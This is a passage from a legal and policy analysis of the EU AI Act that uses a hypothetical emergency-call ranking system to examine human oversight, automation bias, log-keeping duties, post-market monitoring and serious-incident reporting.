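Having a person approve each decision makes sense when decisions are few, serious and not urgent, as with asylum applications. A caseworker can read the file, form a view and then compare it with the system's output. The volume of calls makes this difficult at the dispatch centre. With the lower alarm threshold, the software ranks 90,040 calls a year as non-urgent, and 40 of them are life-threatening. Reviewing them at three minutes each takes a little over 12 hours a day and turns up a life-threatening call about once in 2,250 reviews. If ten dispatchers share the work, each would come across such a call only about once every three months,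 which makes it hard to stay alert for one.

Reviewing a random sample takes much less effort. It protects few individual callers, because most wrong rankings fall outside the sample, but it can show whether the software is getting worse. Reviewing the calls on which the software was least certain protects more callers for the same effort. Suppose 24 of the 40 missed calls are among the 5,000 that scored just below the threshold.

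| Calls that dispatchers review while the caller waits | Number per year | Hours per year | Missed life-threatening calls among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| All calls ranked as non-urgent | 90,040 | 4,502 | 40 |
| A random tenth of them | 9,004 | 450 | 4 |
| The 5,000 closest to the threshold | 5,000 | 250 | 24 |

The targeted review covers 60 percent of the missed calls with about 6 percent of the work. It misses any caller whom the software confidently ranks near the bottom, such as a man who speaks calmly during a stroke. A sensible centre would therefore also review a small random sample of calls to find out what kinds the software gets badly wrong.

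The power to stop the system deals with a different kind of failure, one that affects many outputs at once. After a faulty update, for example, the software might rank only 2 percent of calls as urgent instead of 10 percent. The centre receives about 11 calls an hour, so an hour without an urgent ranking is not unusual. Over a day, though, five or six urgent rankings instead of 27 would be unmistakable. The provider should set off an alarm at that point, since nobody on shift is likely to be counting. The centre also needs enough staff to work without the software.

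Often, people can only stop a system that acts many times a second, because nobody could approve each action. Its safety depends mostly on its built-in limits and on how much harm it can do before somebody notices. For slower systems, a stop button is a poor substitute for review, because a call wrongly ranked low looks like any other low-ranked call, so nobody has a reason to press the button.

### Whether overseers correct wrong outputs

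All of these arrangements assume that people notice errors when they look. The Commission's Joint Research Centre tested this in summer 2023 with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues showed each professional 12 pairs of applicants and asked them to choose one from each pair to hire or lend to. The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers for five minutes and decided how much of a loan to pay back. The professionals earned more if they picked applicants who had done well.

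About a third of the professionals chose without help. Another third saw grades from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality. The rest saw grades from a "generic" AI that strongly favoured men and slightly favoured Germans. The researchers told participants which kind they had, and warned users of the generic AI that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

Despite the warning, participants followed the generic AI as often as the fair one, and they followed neither very closely. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a conference paper on the same experiment, reports that participants chose the AI's favourite only about 55 percent of the time even when its grades differed most, compared with 50 percent expected by chance. The researchers called this algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take advice from software,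 rather than automation bias.

Even this weak influence changed who got chosen. With the generic AI, participants picked Italians less often. The results for gender are less clear. Without AI, women had an advantage of about 4 percentage points over comparable men. According to the conference paper, the generic AI turned this advantage into discrimination against women, but the detailed analysis in the longer report finds that the advantage shrank overall and reversed among male professionals.

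The participants' independence did not improve their choices either. Bankers with the generic AI got back 110 points for every 100 they lent, and would have got 120 by following every recommendation. Recruiters chose people who solved 60 sums on average, compared with 65 if they had followed the AI. Those without AI did no better than chance. The researchers did not test their models on a separate group of applicants, so the figures may overstate the quality of the advice. Still, the participants' own judgment did not measurably improve the results, and it did not filter out the bias.

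People deferred to AI far more in an experiment at the University of Washington. Wilson and colleagues asked 528 participants to screen résumés with simulated language models that preferred candidates of certain races. The participants followed the AI up to 90 percent of the time, according to *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026). *BiasLab* (2026) reports that without AI, people chose candidates from the different groups at equal rates. The bias in their choices therefore came from the software, and the human reviewers mostly failed to correct it.

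Doctors are also susceptible to automation bias. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* cites a randomised study by Wang and colleagues in which 40 clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments on MRI scans. Automation bias accounted for 45.5 percent of their errors when they had AI assistance. That figure is a share of errors, so it does not show how often clinicians accepted wrong advice or whether AI assistance changed how many errors they made.

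Differences between the tasks probably explain much of the gap between 55 and 90 percent. In the European experiment, participants had a few facts about each applicant and little idea of what made someone good at adding up numbers, so they relied on their own preferences. No life depended on the answer in either hiring experiment, and none of the three studies put people under the pressure of an emergency line. For its risk assessment, a provider therefore has to measure how its own users behave with its own interface rather than use a catch rate from the literature.

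It also has to repeat the measurement, because people's behaviour changes over time. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a study by Stevenson in which judges in Kentucky adjusted their decisions to a risk-scoring tool and then drifted back to their old habits. Dispatchers could drift the other way, and may well stop checking the software if it is right thousands of times in a row.

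### What helps people catch errors

The clearest improvement in the Joint Research Centre's experiment came from using a fair AI, which removed the gender gap. This supports the priority that Article 9 gives to design. But German participants still chose fewer Italians, which shows that a fair system does not stop its users from discriminating on their own.

Preparing the overseers can help too. HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* reports that bias in the University of Washington experiment dropped by 13 percent when participants first took an implicit association test, which measures unconscious associations with social groups. The test takes only minutes, but most of the bias remained. It is unclear how long the effect lasts, or whether the test would help with errors unrelated to prejudice.

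In interviews after the European experiment, 13 of the professionals said they lacked guidance on when to override the AI and feedback on whether their decisions had turned out well. They also tended to put their employer's interests before their own idea of fairness. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), a summary of the project, therefore recommends clear rules for overriding, data for overseers on their own performance, and continuous monitoring of the results.

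Other proposals concern overseers' daily work. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends training people on cases the AI is known to have got wrong, and ensuring that overriding it never harms their careers. The second point is easy to overlook. For example, if the centre rewards dispatchers for the number of calls they handle per hour, each careful review costs them money. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) lists questions for companies that hire with AI. The questions cover software that hands uncertain cases to a person, "frictional" designs that deliberately slow users down before they accept an output, and whether more than one person oversees each case.

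These proposals are plausible, but a provider should test them before relying on them. The call company could have dispatchers work through recorded calls at normal speed, some of them wrongly ranked, and compare how many errors they catch with two versions of the interface. The errors should be rare, because a dispatcher who finds one in every ten calls will start to expect them and will probably catch more than she would on an ordinary night.

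### Catching half or a tenth

Suppose the centre has enough staff to review every call ranked as non-urgent. If dispatchers catch half of the 40 missed calls, 20 remain, compared with 36 if they catch a tenth. In both cases the software and the manual are the same, and the provider's file contains the same sentence, "a trained operator reviews every ranking".

| | No review | Dispatchers catch a tenth | Dispatchers catch half |
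|---|---|---|---|
| Life-threatening calls still ranked as non-urgent | 40 | 36 | 20 |
| Share of all 2,000 life-threatening calls | 2% | 1.8% | 1% |
| Additional deaths per year, if a wrong ranking raises the risk of death by 10 percentage points | 4 | 3.6 | 2 |
| Hours of review per call caught | – | 1,126 | 225 |

At the lower catch rate, the centre spends 4,502 hours a year to catch four calls. It would do better to spend most of those hours answering the phone faster. A provider that assumes the higher rate without testing it could report a residual risk of 1 percent when the true figure is 1.8 percent.

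The table's figures also depend on dispatchers never making a correct ranking worse. If dispatchers can move calls down as well as up, and they wrongly downgrade 1 percent of the 1,960 life-threatening calls that the software ranked correctly, they create about 20 new errors, about as many as they fix by catching half of the missed calls. To limit these errors, the provider could let any dispatcher move a call up at once but ask for a second opinion before anyone moves one down.

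Oversight can also help some groups more than others, even when the average result is good. Half of the 40 missed calls come from people who speak the local language poorly, and dispatchers may find these callers as hard to understand as the software does. Suppose dispatchers catch 14 of the 20 missed calls from fluent speakers but only 6 of the 20 from the others. The miss rate falls to 0.3 percent for fluent speakers and to 7 percent for the rest. Fewer people die in both groups, but the miss rate for less fluent speakers rises from nine times that of fluent speakers to 21 times. In that case, an interpreter on call might do more good than another hour of training on automation bias.

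### Whether oversight shifts the blame

Some critics think human oversight can protect the maker of a system at the operator's expense. Elish called this a "moral crumple zone" in an article that *Humanwashing* (2026) cites. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, the operator of an automated system can take the blame for a failure she had little power to prevent, which protects the technology's reputation.

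This could easily happen at the dispatch centre. The provider's instructions say that an operator must check every ranking, and Article 26(1) obliges the centre to follow them. On New Year's Eve, an exhausted operator with dozens of calls waiting accepts a wrong ranking after four seconds, and the caller dies. The provider argues that its manual required a proper check, and the centre blames the operator. Article 14 gives the provider some support, because it allows oversight to consist entirely of measures that the deployer carries out. It also requires only that the system enable people to stay aware of automation bias, and a provider might claim that a warning deep in the manual is enough.

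Defenders of the Act can point to Article 14, which requires that people can oversee the system effectively and that any measure left to the deployer is appropriate for the deployer to carry out. An instruction that requires 12 hours of review a day is not appropriate for a centre with one operator on shift, at least if the provider knew or could have known how such centres work. Article 9 also does not let the provider substitute an instruction for a feasible redesign. The provider can hardly claim that over-reliance was unexpected, because Article 14 mentions it explicitly. *Trust and Transparency in AI* (2025) also reports the argument that a system which makes effective oversight difficult could count as a defective product. If courts accept this argument, an unworkable oversight plan would count against the provider instead of excusing it.

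The defenders are right about the law, but the critics are right to worry about practice because most providers of Annex III systems assess their own oversight measures. Until the duties start in December 2027, whether there is a real human fallback depends on contracts, as *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* points out. A dispatch centre that buys such software today should therefore ask for the results of an oversight test at a realistic workload and the number of staff the provider assumed.

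Those two documents would also help to assign blame fairly. If the provider tested its software with four dispatchers on shift and said so clearly, a centre that left one person alone is at fault. If the provider never tested whether anyone could do the reviews, the fault is largely the provider's. Records of overrides can show what people did. The operator has no duty under Article 26(2), which binds her employer. Her exhaustion is evidence that the centre failed to give her the necessary support, but whether it owes the family damages depends on national fault law.

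## Recording and keeping logs

High-risk AI systems must be able to keep logs, which are automatic records of events during operation. An investigator needs a record made at the time to establish, for example, that an operator accepted a wrong ranking after four seconds, because nobody will remember the call accurately a year later.

Logs are different from the reports of serious incidents that companies send to the authorities, so the phrase "incident logging" is misleading. The software logs every call, including the thousands that go well. A person writes an incident report, under a deadline, after somebody has noticed a harm. If nobody notices a wrong ranking, there is no report, and the log may be the only record of it.

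### What a system must be able to record

*Article 12*, in the European Commission's online edition, requires that high-risk systems "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout their lifetime. The logs must help to identify situations that could make the system dangerous or lead to a substantial modification, help the provider monitor the system after sale, and help the deployer monitor its operation. The article does not list compensation as a purpose, so a log can comply and still lack what an injured person would need to prove a claim.

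For most systems, the Act lets the provider decide what the log entries contain, as long as the recorded events make the system's functioning traceable to a degree appropriate to its intended purpose. The Act sets a minimum content only for remote biometric identification: the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. If the system fails to recognise a wanted person, the image need not be kept, so the log may contain no trace of the error. Storing every input, however, would create an enormous archive of images of passers-by.

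Article 12 requires a logging function but does not expressly require anyone to keep it on. A dispatch centre that turned it off to save storage would probably still break the law, because it must monitor the system and follow the provider's instructions, which must, where relevant, explain how to collect, store and interpret the logs.

### Who keeps the logs, and for how long

Articles 19 and 26(6) require the provider and the deployer to keep the logs that each controls for a period appropriate to the system's intended purpose, and for at least six months unless other EU or national law provides otherwise. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up text, shows that the 2026 amendments left these rules unchanged.

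The Act does not specify when the six-month minimum for keeping logs begins, but the natural starting point is when the system records the event. A longer period may be appropriate for a system whose errors could cause deaths.

| Record | Who keeps it | Minimum period |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation, quality management documentation and declaration of conformity | Provider | Ten years after the system goes on the market |
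| Logs under the provider's control | Provider | Six months |
| Logs under the deployer's control | Deployer | Six months |

Article 18 sets the ten-year period for keeping documentation. In 2031, an inspector could still look up how many life-threatening calls the software missed in tests, but might be unable to find out whether it missed a particular call. Member states must also set out how the documentation stays available if the provider goes bankrupt, but the Act contains no such rule for logs.

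The Act does not define "control". If the call software runs on the provider's servers, the provider probably controls the scores, while the dispatch centre's telephone system records when an operator picked up. An investigator needs both, and can combine them only if the two systems use the same call number and their clocks are synchronised. If the telephone system's clock is two minutes slow, an operator may appear to have answered a call before the software ranked it. The contract between the provider and the dispatch centre should therefore specify which records each of them stores.

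Under Article 21, authorities can demand access to the logs a provider controls, but must treat them as confidential. Neither that article nor the rules on keeping logs give a caller's family a right to see the logs.

### What the draft standards add

Two draft standards would supply some of the missing detail. The international draft, ISO/IEC 24970, contains the technical specification, and the European draft, prEN 18229-1, builds on it and links it to the Act (Smith, 2026, *Two standards, one architecture*).

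Under the draft of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) that went out for comment, providers choose which events to log according to risk. An entry can contain a timestamp, its source, a code for the type of event, the data itself and a severity level. Software errors, unusual inputs, signs of bias and human interventions can all trigger an entry. The provider has to document why it chose those events, any limits due to privacy and what happens when the log's memory is full. A system that overwrites its oldest entries could lose some of the records from a very busy period.

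CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, the European draft, also counts the absence of an expected change as an event. The emergency-call software could therefore log that nobody opened a call within three minutes. If a hazard can cause irreversible harm, the draft would require companies to keep logs until it is possible to identify and attribute the harm. Since death is irreversible, six months would often be too short for this software. But the company has to set the period in advance, without knowing how long an inquiry into a death will take.

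The European draft defines traceability more narrowly than an injured person might hope. The logs should let an authority or the provider verify that the system worked like the version on the market and stayed within its intended purpose, but software can meet both conditions and still make an error such as ranking a heart attack as non-urgent.

Neither draft creates a presumption of compliance yet. ISO/IEC 24970 reached the final-draft stage in spring 2026, and the European draft went out for formal comment in May. CEN and CENELEC (2025) had wanted the standards available by the last quarter of 2026, but the European draft is planned for publication on 30 May 2027. That would give providers of Annex III systems about six months before their duties start.

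### A log entry for one emergency call

Suppose a woman with chest pain calls the dispatch centre on the evening of 10 January 2028. She speaks the local language poorly, waits twelve minutes for an answer and later dies. The entry below would let an investigator reconstruct how the software and the operator handled her call. The entry's checksum is a short code that reveals later changes to the recording.

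| Field | Entry | What is hard to establish without it |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Received 21:14:07, ranked 21:14:41, answered 21:26:12 | How long she waited, and at which stage |
| Input reference | Recording 20280110-0231, with checksum | What she said, and whether the recording is intact |
| Model version | 1.0.2 | Whether the centre used the version that the provider had tested |
| Score | 0.06 | Whether the software narrowly missed the emergency or was confidently wrong |
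| Threshold | 0.08 | Whether another setting would have made the call urgent |
| Ranking shown | Non-urgent, last of five waiting calls | What the operator saw |
| Operator's action | Operator 7 received the three-minute alert at 21:17:07 and confirmed the ranking at 21:17:11 | Whether anyone reviewed the ranking, and for how long |

The software missed this emergency because it scored the call 0.06, just below the threshold of 0.08. Suppose the provider had delivered the software with a threshold of 0.05, and the centre had raised it after a busy weekend. At the original setting, the software would have marked the call as urgent. If the log did not record the threshold, the provider could blame the centre for changing the setting, the centre could deny that the change came before the call, and the score alone would not show which threshold applied at the time.

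The last row is evidence against the operator, because nobody can assess a call properly in four seconds. But the log also shows that five callers were waiting, and the roster may show that she was alone. ISO/IEC's draft lists user load among the conditions a log can include. A centre that records its operators' actions but not their working conditions makes it easier to blame them for its own staffing decisions.

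The family may sue the same company that holds the log. Article 12 does not expressly prohibit altering entries, although altering them to mislead a court would break other laws. In a non-binding guide, Spain's AI supervisory agency advises companies to protect records against unauthorised changes and control access to them (AESIA, 2025). The provider could, for example, send a checksum of each day's entries to the dispatch centre, so that neither could later rewrite them unnoticed.

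### Why the software gave that score

Even a complete log entry contains only what went into the software and what came out, not why the score was 0.06. The software calculates the score using perhaps millions of learned numbers, and a person cannot find the reason by reading them.

An investigator could still test possible explanations by having a fluent speaker read out the woman's words and running the new recording through version 1.0.2. If the score rises to 0.30, the woman's pronunciation probably made much of the difference. If it stays at 0.06, the software may have misjudged the words themselves.

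This test needs a working copy of the old version. Article 18 lists the documents that the provider must keep, but does not expressly list the trained model. A provider could therefore keep every required document for ten years and still be unable to repeat the calculation. If the software also writes a short reason for each ranking, the log can store it, but that reason is another output and may not match what determined the score.

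Tracing the error to its origin also requires records from development. aai-institute's *Record-Keeping*, an engineering guide to Article 12, combines logs of individual outputs with records of experiments, data versions and training runs. With these, an engineer could see which recordings version 1.0.2 was trained on and whether they included enough callers with foreign accents.

### Logs and the time limits for claims

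The revised Product Liability Directive (European Parliament and Council, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853*, 2024) gives injured people three years to start proceedings from when they know, or reasonably should know, about the damage, the defect and the company that is liable. They must also start within ten years of the day the product went on the market. According to the European Parliament's summary of the directive, *Liability for defective products*, this ten-year limit extends to 25 years if medical evidence shows that an injury's symptoms are slow to emerge.

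If the dispatch centre's copy went on the market on 3 January 2028, the periods for the woman's call end roughly as follows.

| Date | What ends |
|---|---|
| 10 July 2028 | Minimum period for keeping the log |
| 10 January 2031 | Time to sue, if the family knew everything on the day of the call |
| 3 January 2038 | Provider's duty to keep the technical documentation, and the outer limit for most claims |
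| 3 January 2053 | Outer limit for injuries that are slow to appear |

Even a family that knew everything immediately could sue as late as two and a half years after the log's minimum retention period ended. More likely, they would learn about the ranking later. If a former employee tells them on 1 March 2029, and they then know everything they need, they have until 1 March 2032 to sue. The centre could have deleted the log more than three and a half years before that deadline.

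The 25-year limit matters little for emergency calls, but it could matter for AI software that sets radiotherapy doses, because an overdose might cause cancer fifteen years later. If the log was kept for only six months, its information would be gone by then, unless it had also been kept under rules on medical records.

The duty to keep a log can also outlast the time allowed for a product liability claim, because the outer limit on such claims depends on the date of sale. The centre would have to keep the log of a call on 10 October 2037 until April 2038, three months after a product liability claim had expired. Fault claims under national law have their own time limits.

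### Reasons to keep logs longer

Other laws may require logs to be kept for longer. Financial institutions subject to EU governance rules, for instance, must keep their logs as part of the documentation that financial services law requires. A court may presume that a product was defective if the defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence. The duty to disclose covers only evidence at the defendant's disposal, however, so lawfully deleting logs may not trigger the presumption.

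A company may also need the log to defend itself. If the software had ranked the woman's call as urgent and an operator had moved it down, the provider would want to prove that. AESIA lists support in litigation among the benefits of keeping good records.

Longer retention also makes it easier to detect faults that affect small groups. The software receives about 100 life-threatening calls every six months from people who speak the local language poorly, and misses about 10 of them. If an update raised the miss rate to 15 percent, the provider would expect 15 missed calls in six months, but even without the update, chance would produce at least 15 in about one half-year out of fourteen. Over two years, the provider would expect 60 missed calls instead of 40, a difference that chance would very rarely produce.

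### Reasons to delete them

A recording of an emergency call can contain a name, an address and a diagnosis. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, lets organisations keep personal data in identifiable form only as long as their purpose requires. AESIA therefore recommends deleting records securely after an appropriate period. According to *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by the German engineering association VDE, ISO/IEC's draft says that only logs needed for regulatory or legal purposes should go into long-term storage. Deletion also protects operators, because their employer can use a log that times every review to the second to monitor them.

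The Act does not resolve this conflict. Its six-month minimum applies unless other law, "in particular" data protection law, provides otherwise, so the period could in principle be shorter. But the GDPR sets no fixed number of months for such logs. For the first six months, a company can normally rely on its duty under the Act to justify keeping personal data. After that, it needs another justification. A possible lawsuit is a good reason to keep the file of a caller who has died or complained, but a weak reason to keep every call for ten years.

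A sensible compromise would base retention periods on what happened to the patient. The dispatch centre could keep complete records of the 2,000 life-threatening calls a year for ten years and delete the other recordings after six months. After ten years it would hold about 69,000 recordings (20,000 from life-threatening calls and 49,000 from the last six months of other calls) instead of a million. For long-term statistics, it could keep scores, thresholds and model versions without names or voices. It would still need a legal basis for the recordings it keeps. Shorter periods might be enough for patients who recovered fully.

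This works only if hospitals tell the centre within six months which calls were life-threatening. A patient might survive a stroke with lasting damage without anyone connecting the damage to the delay on the phone. If the hospital never reports the case, the centre will delete the recording of her call along with those of minor calls.

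## Monitoring after release and reporting serious incidents

A log can show that the software ranked a call as non-urgent, but not that the caller was having a heart attack. The provider can learn that only from others, such as a hospital, an ambulance crew or the caller's family. The AI Act therefore requires providers to collect information on how their systems perform in use, which it calls post-market monitoring. Providers must also notify the authorities when a system has contributed to serious harm.

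### What the provider has to monitor

Article 72 requires the provider to "actively and systematically" collect, document and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, so the provider cannot just wait for complaints. The data, which may come from deployers or other sources, must allow the provider to judge whether the system still meets the Act's requirements, such as those on accuracy and human oversight. The monitoring should be proportionate to the technology and its risks.

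Where relevant, the provider must also analyse how its system interacts with other AI systems. Suppose the dispatch centre adds an AI translator that mistranslates "pressure on my chest" as "stress". The ranking software would then miss more heart attacks, even though nobody had changed it.

The monitoring must follow a written plan. This plan is part of the technical documentation, so it has to exist before the first sale. For the call software, a useful plan would include the hospitals that supply outcomes, the number of missed calls that triggers an inquiry, and who may change the alarm threshold. The provider's findings feed into its risk assessment under Article 9. If the data show in September that the software missed many calls involving tourists in August, the provider has to reassess that risk before the next summer.

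The original Act required the Commission to prescribe a binding template for these plans. The 2026 amendments replaced it with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027. The European Union wanted to let providers adapt the plan to their own organisation, which is reasonable because a maker of exam software needs different data from a maker of call software. But this also makes competing products harder to compare. One company may report missed calls as a share of life-threatening calls and another as a share of all calls. For the original version of the call software, those figures were 5 percent and 0.1 percent. Providers of Annex III systems will also have only three months between the deadline for the guidance and the start of their main duties.

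### What the deployer has to do

The dispatch centre has more direct contact with callers than the provider does. Under Article 26(5), it must monitor the software according to the instructions for use and, where relevant, pass information to the provider for post-market monitoring. The article does not specify how much data the centre must share or how often. A provider that needs monthly outcome data should therefore have the contract require it and set out a legal basis for sharing medical information.

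If a dispatch centre has reason to think that its call-ranking software may be dangerous even when used as instructed, it must inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority without undue delay, and it must stop using the software. Stopping is usually safe for a recruitment tool because applications can wait. The dispatch centre, however, would have to answer calls in order of arrival, which on a busy night could cause more deaths than continuing to use the software.

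Article 26(5) makes no exception for such cases. But the centre can argue that the duty to stop applies only when the risk exceeds what is reasonable and acceptable for the system's purpose, which is how EU market surveillance law defines a product presenting a risk. On this view, the centre might keep using software for a few days even if it misses 4 percent of life-threatening calls, provided the alternative is worse. The centre would be wise to compare the two before it buys the software, because it will have little time to do so during a crisis.

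### How long it takes to notice a rise in missed calls

Suppose an update doubles the software's miss rate from 2 percent to 4 percent of life-threatening calls. The provider wants at least an 80 percent chance of noticing such a rise, and accepts a 5 percent chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed. The usual formula for a one-sided test gives the number of life-threatening calls it needs:

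n = (1.645 × √(0.02 × 0.98) + 0.842 × √(0.04 × 0.96))² / (0.04 − 0.02)² ≈ 390

The numbers 1.645 and 0.842 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5 percent and 80 percent. The square roots measure how much the results vary by chance at each miss rate. Among 390 life-threatening calls, the provider would expect about 8 misses at the old rate and 16 at the new one, and would raise the alarm at 13.

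A centre with 2,000 life-threatening calls a year takes 71 days to receive 390 of them. In that time, the faulty update causes about eight additional missed calls. If a wrong ranking raises the risk of death by 10 percentage points, as in the earlier examples, those missed calls would lead to roughly one additional death before the alarm.

Smaller changes, and changes that affect only a small group, take much longer to detect. The table uses the same error rates and an assumed 2,000 life-threatening calls a year at each centre, 200 of them from people who speak the local language poorly.

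| Rise in the miss rate | Life-threatening calls needed | Time with one centre | Time with five centres |
|---|---|---|---|
| All callers, from 2% to 4% | 390 | 71 days | 14 days |
| All callers, from 2% to 3% | 1,400 | 8 months | 7 weeks |
| Poor speakers, from 10% to 20% | 69 | 4 months | 25 days |
| Poor speakers, from 10% to 15% | 250 | 15 months | 3 months |

The last column is a good reason to make the provider responsible for monitoring. Each centre sees only its own calls, while the provider can combine the data from all its customers and notice a fault five times as fast. Combining the data can also hide a fault that affects only one centre, so the provider should check each centre's data as well as the combined data.

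These times assume that somebody finds out which calls were life-threatening. If hospitals report only half of the outcomes, each period doubles. The problem is worse if the missing outcomes are mainly those of life-threatening calls that the software missed, which is quite likely. A caller whom the software ranks last may give up and take a taxi, or die at home, and no ambulance record will connect her to the call. The measured miss rate could then stay at 2 percent while the true rate rises.

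Faster signals do not solve this problem. The provider could monitor the share of calls that the software ranks as urgent, which it knows immediately and without any hospital's help. This would reveal a collapse of the software, but not a doubling of missed emergencies. If the software missed 80 life-threatening calls a year instead of 40, the number of urgent rankings would fall from 9,960 to 9,920, a change of 0.4 percent that nobody would notice.

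Testing more often also makes false alarms more likely. A centre that runs the test on each new batch of 390 calls will run it about five times a year, with a 23 percent chance of at least one false alarm per year even if the software never changes. The plan should therefore specify what happens after an alarm. A sensible first step is to have experienced dispatchers listen to the missed calls, because they may notice a common cause long before the statistics are conclusive.

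### Correcting or withdrawing a system

Under Article 20, a provider that has reason to think its system does not comply with the Act must immediately bring it into compliance, withdraw it, disable it or recall it, as appropriate. A withdrawal stops further sales, while a recall also covers copies that customers already have. The provider must inform its distributors and, where applicable, the deployers. If the system is dangerous, the provider must also investigate the causes and inform the market surveillance authority, even if nobody has been harmed.

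The doubled miss rate could trigger this duty, because the provider promised a miss rate of 2 percent in the instructions for use. The provider could go back to the previous version while it looks for the fault. If it changes the software instead, the change may count as a substantial modification and require a new conformity assessment, unless the provider planned for it in the first assessment. Providers would therefore do well to describe and test likely corrections, such as a lower alarm threshold, before the first sale.

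### Which harms count as serious incidents

A provider also has to report serious incidents. Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to a person's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, an infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

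The Commission had to publish guidance on serious incidents by 2 August 2025, but it issued only a draft, on 26 September 2025, and took comments until 7 November. Latham & Watkins, a law firm, expected the final version to apply from August 2026, and Interoperable Europe, an EU portal on digital public services, lists the guidance among the Commission's tasks for 2026. However, Latvijas Banka still listed it as a draft after the July 2026 amendments, and it appears to have remained one in early December. Providers therefore have to work with a non-binding draft that the Commission may still change.

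The table combines the Act's deadlines, which run from when the provider becomes aware of the incident, with the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act*.

| What happened | Latest report | Reading in the draft guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Death | 10 days | No further definition |
| Serious harm to health | 15 days | Includes harm that requires or prolongs a hospital stay |
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | Irreversible if, for example, somebody has to rebuild a facility or essential records are lost for good |
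| Infringement of obligations that protect fundamental rights | 15 days | Only significant interference on a large scale |
| Serious harm to property or the environment | 15 days | Property must be unusable for its purpose, and the damage must exceed 5% of the purchase price |
| Widespread infringement affecting people in several member states | 2 days | Only if it is also a serious incident |

A provider must report a serious incident immediately once it has established a causal link between the AI system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. For a death, suspicion of a link is enough. The deadlines are outer limits, so although a provider has a longer deadline for a death than for a broken power station, it may not wait until that deadline if it already suspects a link.

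The definition of harm to health covers many of the call software's errors. A heart attack patient who waits twelve minutes longer may survive but spend an extra week in hospital, which counts as a serious incident under the draft guidance. Even software that performs as promised could therefore lead to dozens of reports a year, each requiring an investigation. For medical devices, EU law lets manufacturers summarise similar, well-understood incidents in periodic reports. Article 73 has no such option. A simplified form for repeated incidents would be a useful addition to the guidance, if the article's wording allows it.

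The property threshold works less well. A provider would apparently have to report a faulty toy that breaks a €40 lamp, because the damage exceeds 5 percent of the lamp's price and the lamp no longer works. But if a faulty control system causes €15 million of damage to a plant that cost €400 million, the damage is 3.75 percent of the price and falls below the threshold. The draft also mentions the effect on people's livelihoods, the cultural value of the property and the total monetary value of the harm, but a provider can't tell how to weigh these factors against the 5 percent, which looks like a strict minimum. The final guidance would be clearer with an amount in euros.

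### Whether one violated right is enough

The Act refers to "serious" harm to health, property and the environment, but to any "infringement" of obligations that protect fundamental rights. *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* (2024), a legal analysis written before the draft, interprets this wording to mean that the Act does not rank the harms by severity and that any one of them triggers a report. On that reading, a provider would have to report even a single case in which its software rejected an applicant because of her ethnicity.

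The European Commission disagrees. It argues that Article 73 applies only to serious incidents, and that without a filter authorities would receive many reports that need no action. It would therefore require reports only for significant interference on a large scale. Its examples are a recruitment system that excludes candidates by ethnicity or gender, and a credit scoring system that excludes people from certain neighbourhoods.

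The Commission has a practical point, because authorities should not have to spend time on a data protection breach that affects one email address. But requiring a large scale goes further than necessary. A wrong asylum decision can send one person back to a country where he faces torture, which is grave however many others the system treated correctly. A filter based on gravity or scale would exclude trivial reports but keep such cases. The Court of Justice may also decide that lawmakers left out the word "serious" on purpose, so a provider that ignores grave individual cases takes a risk.

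The call software has a much higher miss rate for people who speak the local language poorly. No single call reveals this difference, so the provider can find it only through monitoring. It is unclear whether 200 such callers a year amount to a large scale. Engineers also cannot tell from the data whether the difference infringes any obligation, because that is a legal question. A cautious provider would report the difference with its figures and let the authority classify it.

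### Whether the system caused the harm

In most cases, a person acts between the AI system's output and the harm. Under the draft guidance, the incident may still be reportable. In one of its examples, a system wrongly classifies a patient as low risk, so a doctor overlooks a condition she would otherwise have found easily. The emergency-call software causes harm in the same indirect way when a dispatcher relies on its ranking.

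The text contains two conflicting standards of probability, and it matters which one applies. Suppose the software misses 40 callers in a year, 12 of them die, and 8 of those 12 would have died even with a correct ranking. The software then caused four deaths, but nobody can tell which four. For any one of the 12, the probability that the ranking caused the death is one in three.

The draft defines causation partly in terms of what was "more probable". If a provider reported only deaths that the software had more likely than not caused, it might report none of the 12. Under Article 73(4), however, a provider must report a death as soon as it suspects a causal relationship. A probability of one in three is surely enough for suspicion, so the provider should report all 12. Reporting eight deaths that the software did not cause is a small drawback compared with the benefit of informing the authority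 of the four that it did.

The draft would also limit reports to cases where people used the system for its intended purpose or misused it in a foreseeable way, and where the incident was not due to "unexpected errors" by users. Some limit of this kind makes sense. If an operator feeds the software recordings from a television drama to amuse his colleagues while a real caller waits, the provider can learn little from the incident. But the Act's definition of a serious incident has no exception for user error, and providers may apply the exclusion too broadly, since they would be the first to decide which errors were unexpected.

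An operator's error in confirming a wrong ranking after four seconds is hardly unexpected, since Article 14 mentions automation bias. A centre's decision to change a setting that the software allows it to change is hardly unexpected either. The exclusion should therefore cover few cases. The centre's own duty to notify the authority is a further safeguard, since a provider that stays silent must expect the authority to know already.

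### Who receives the report

The provider normally reports to the market surveillance authority of the member state where the incident occurred. If the provider does not know where it occurred, the draft uses the deployer's business address instead. The authority must take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving the report and must immediately notify the Commission. If the incident concerns fundamental rights, the authority also informs the national bodies that protect them, such as an equality body.

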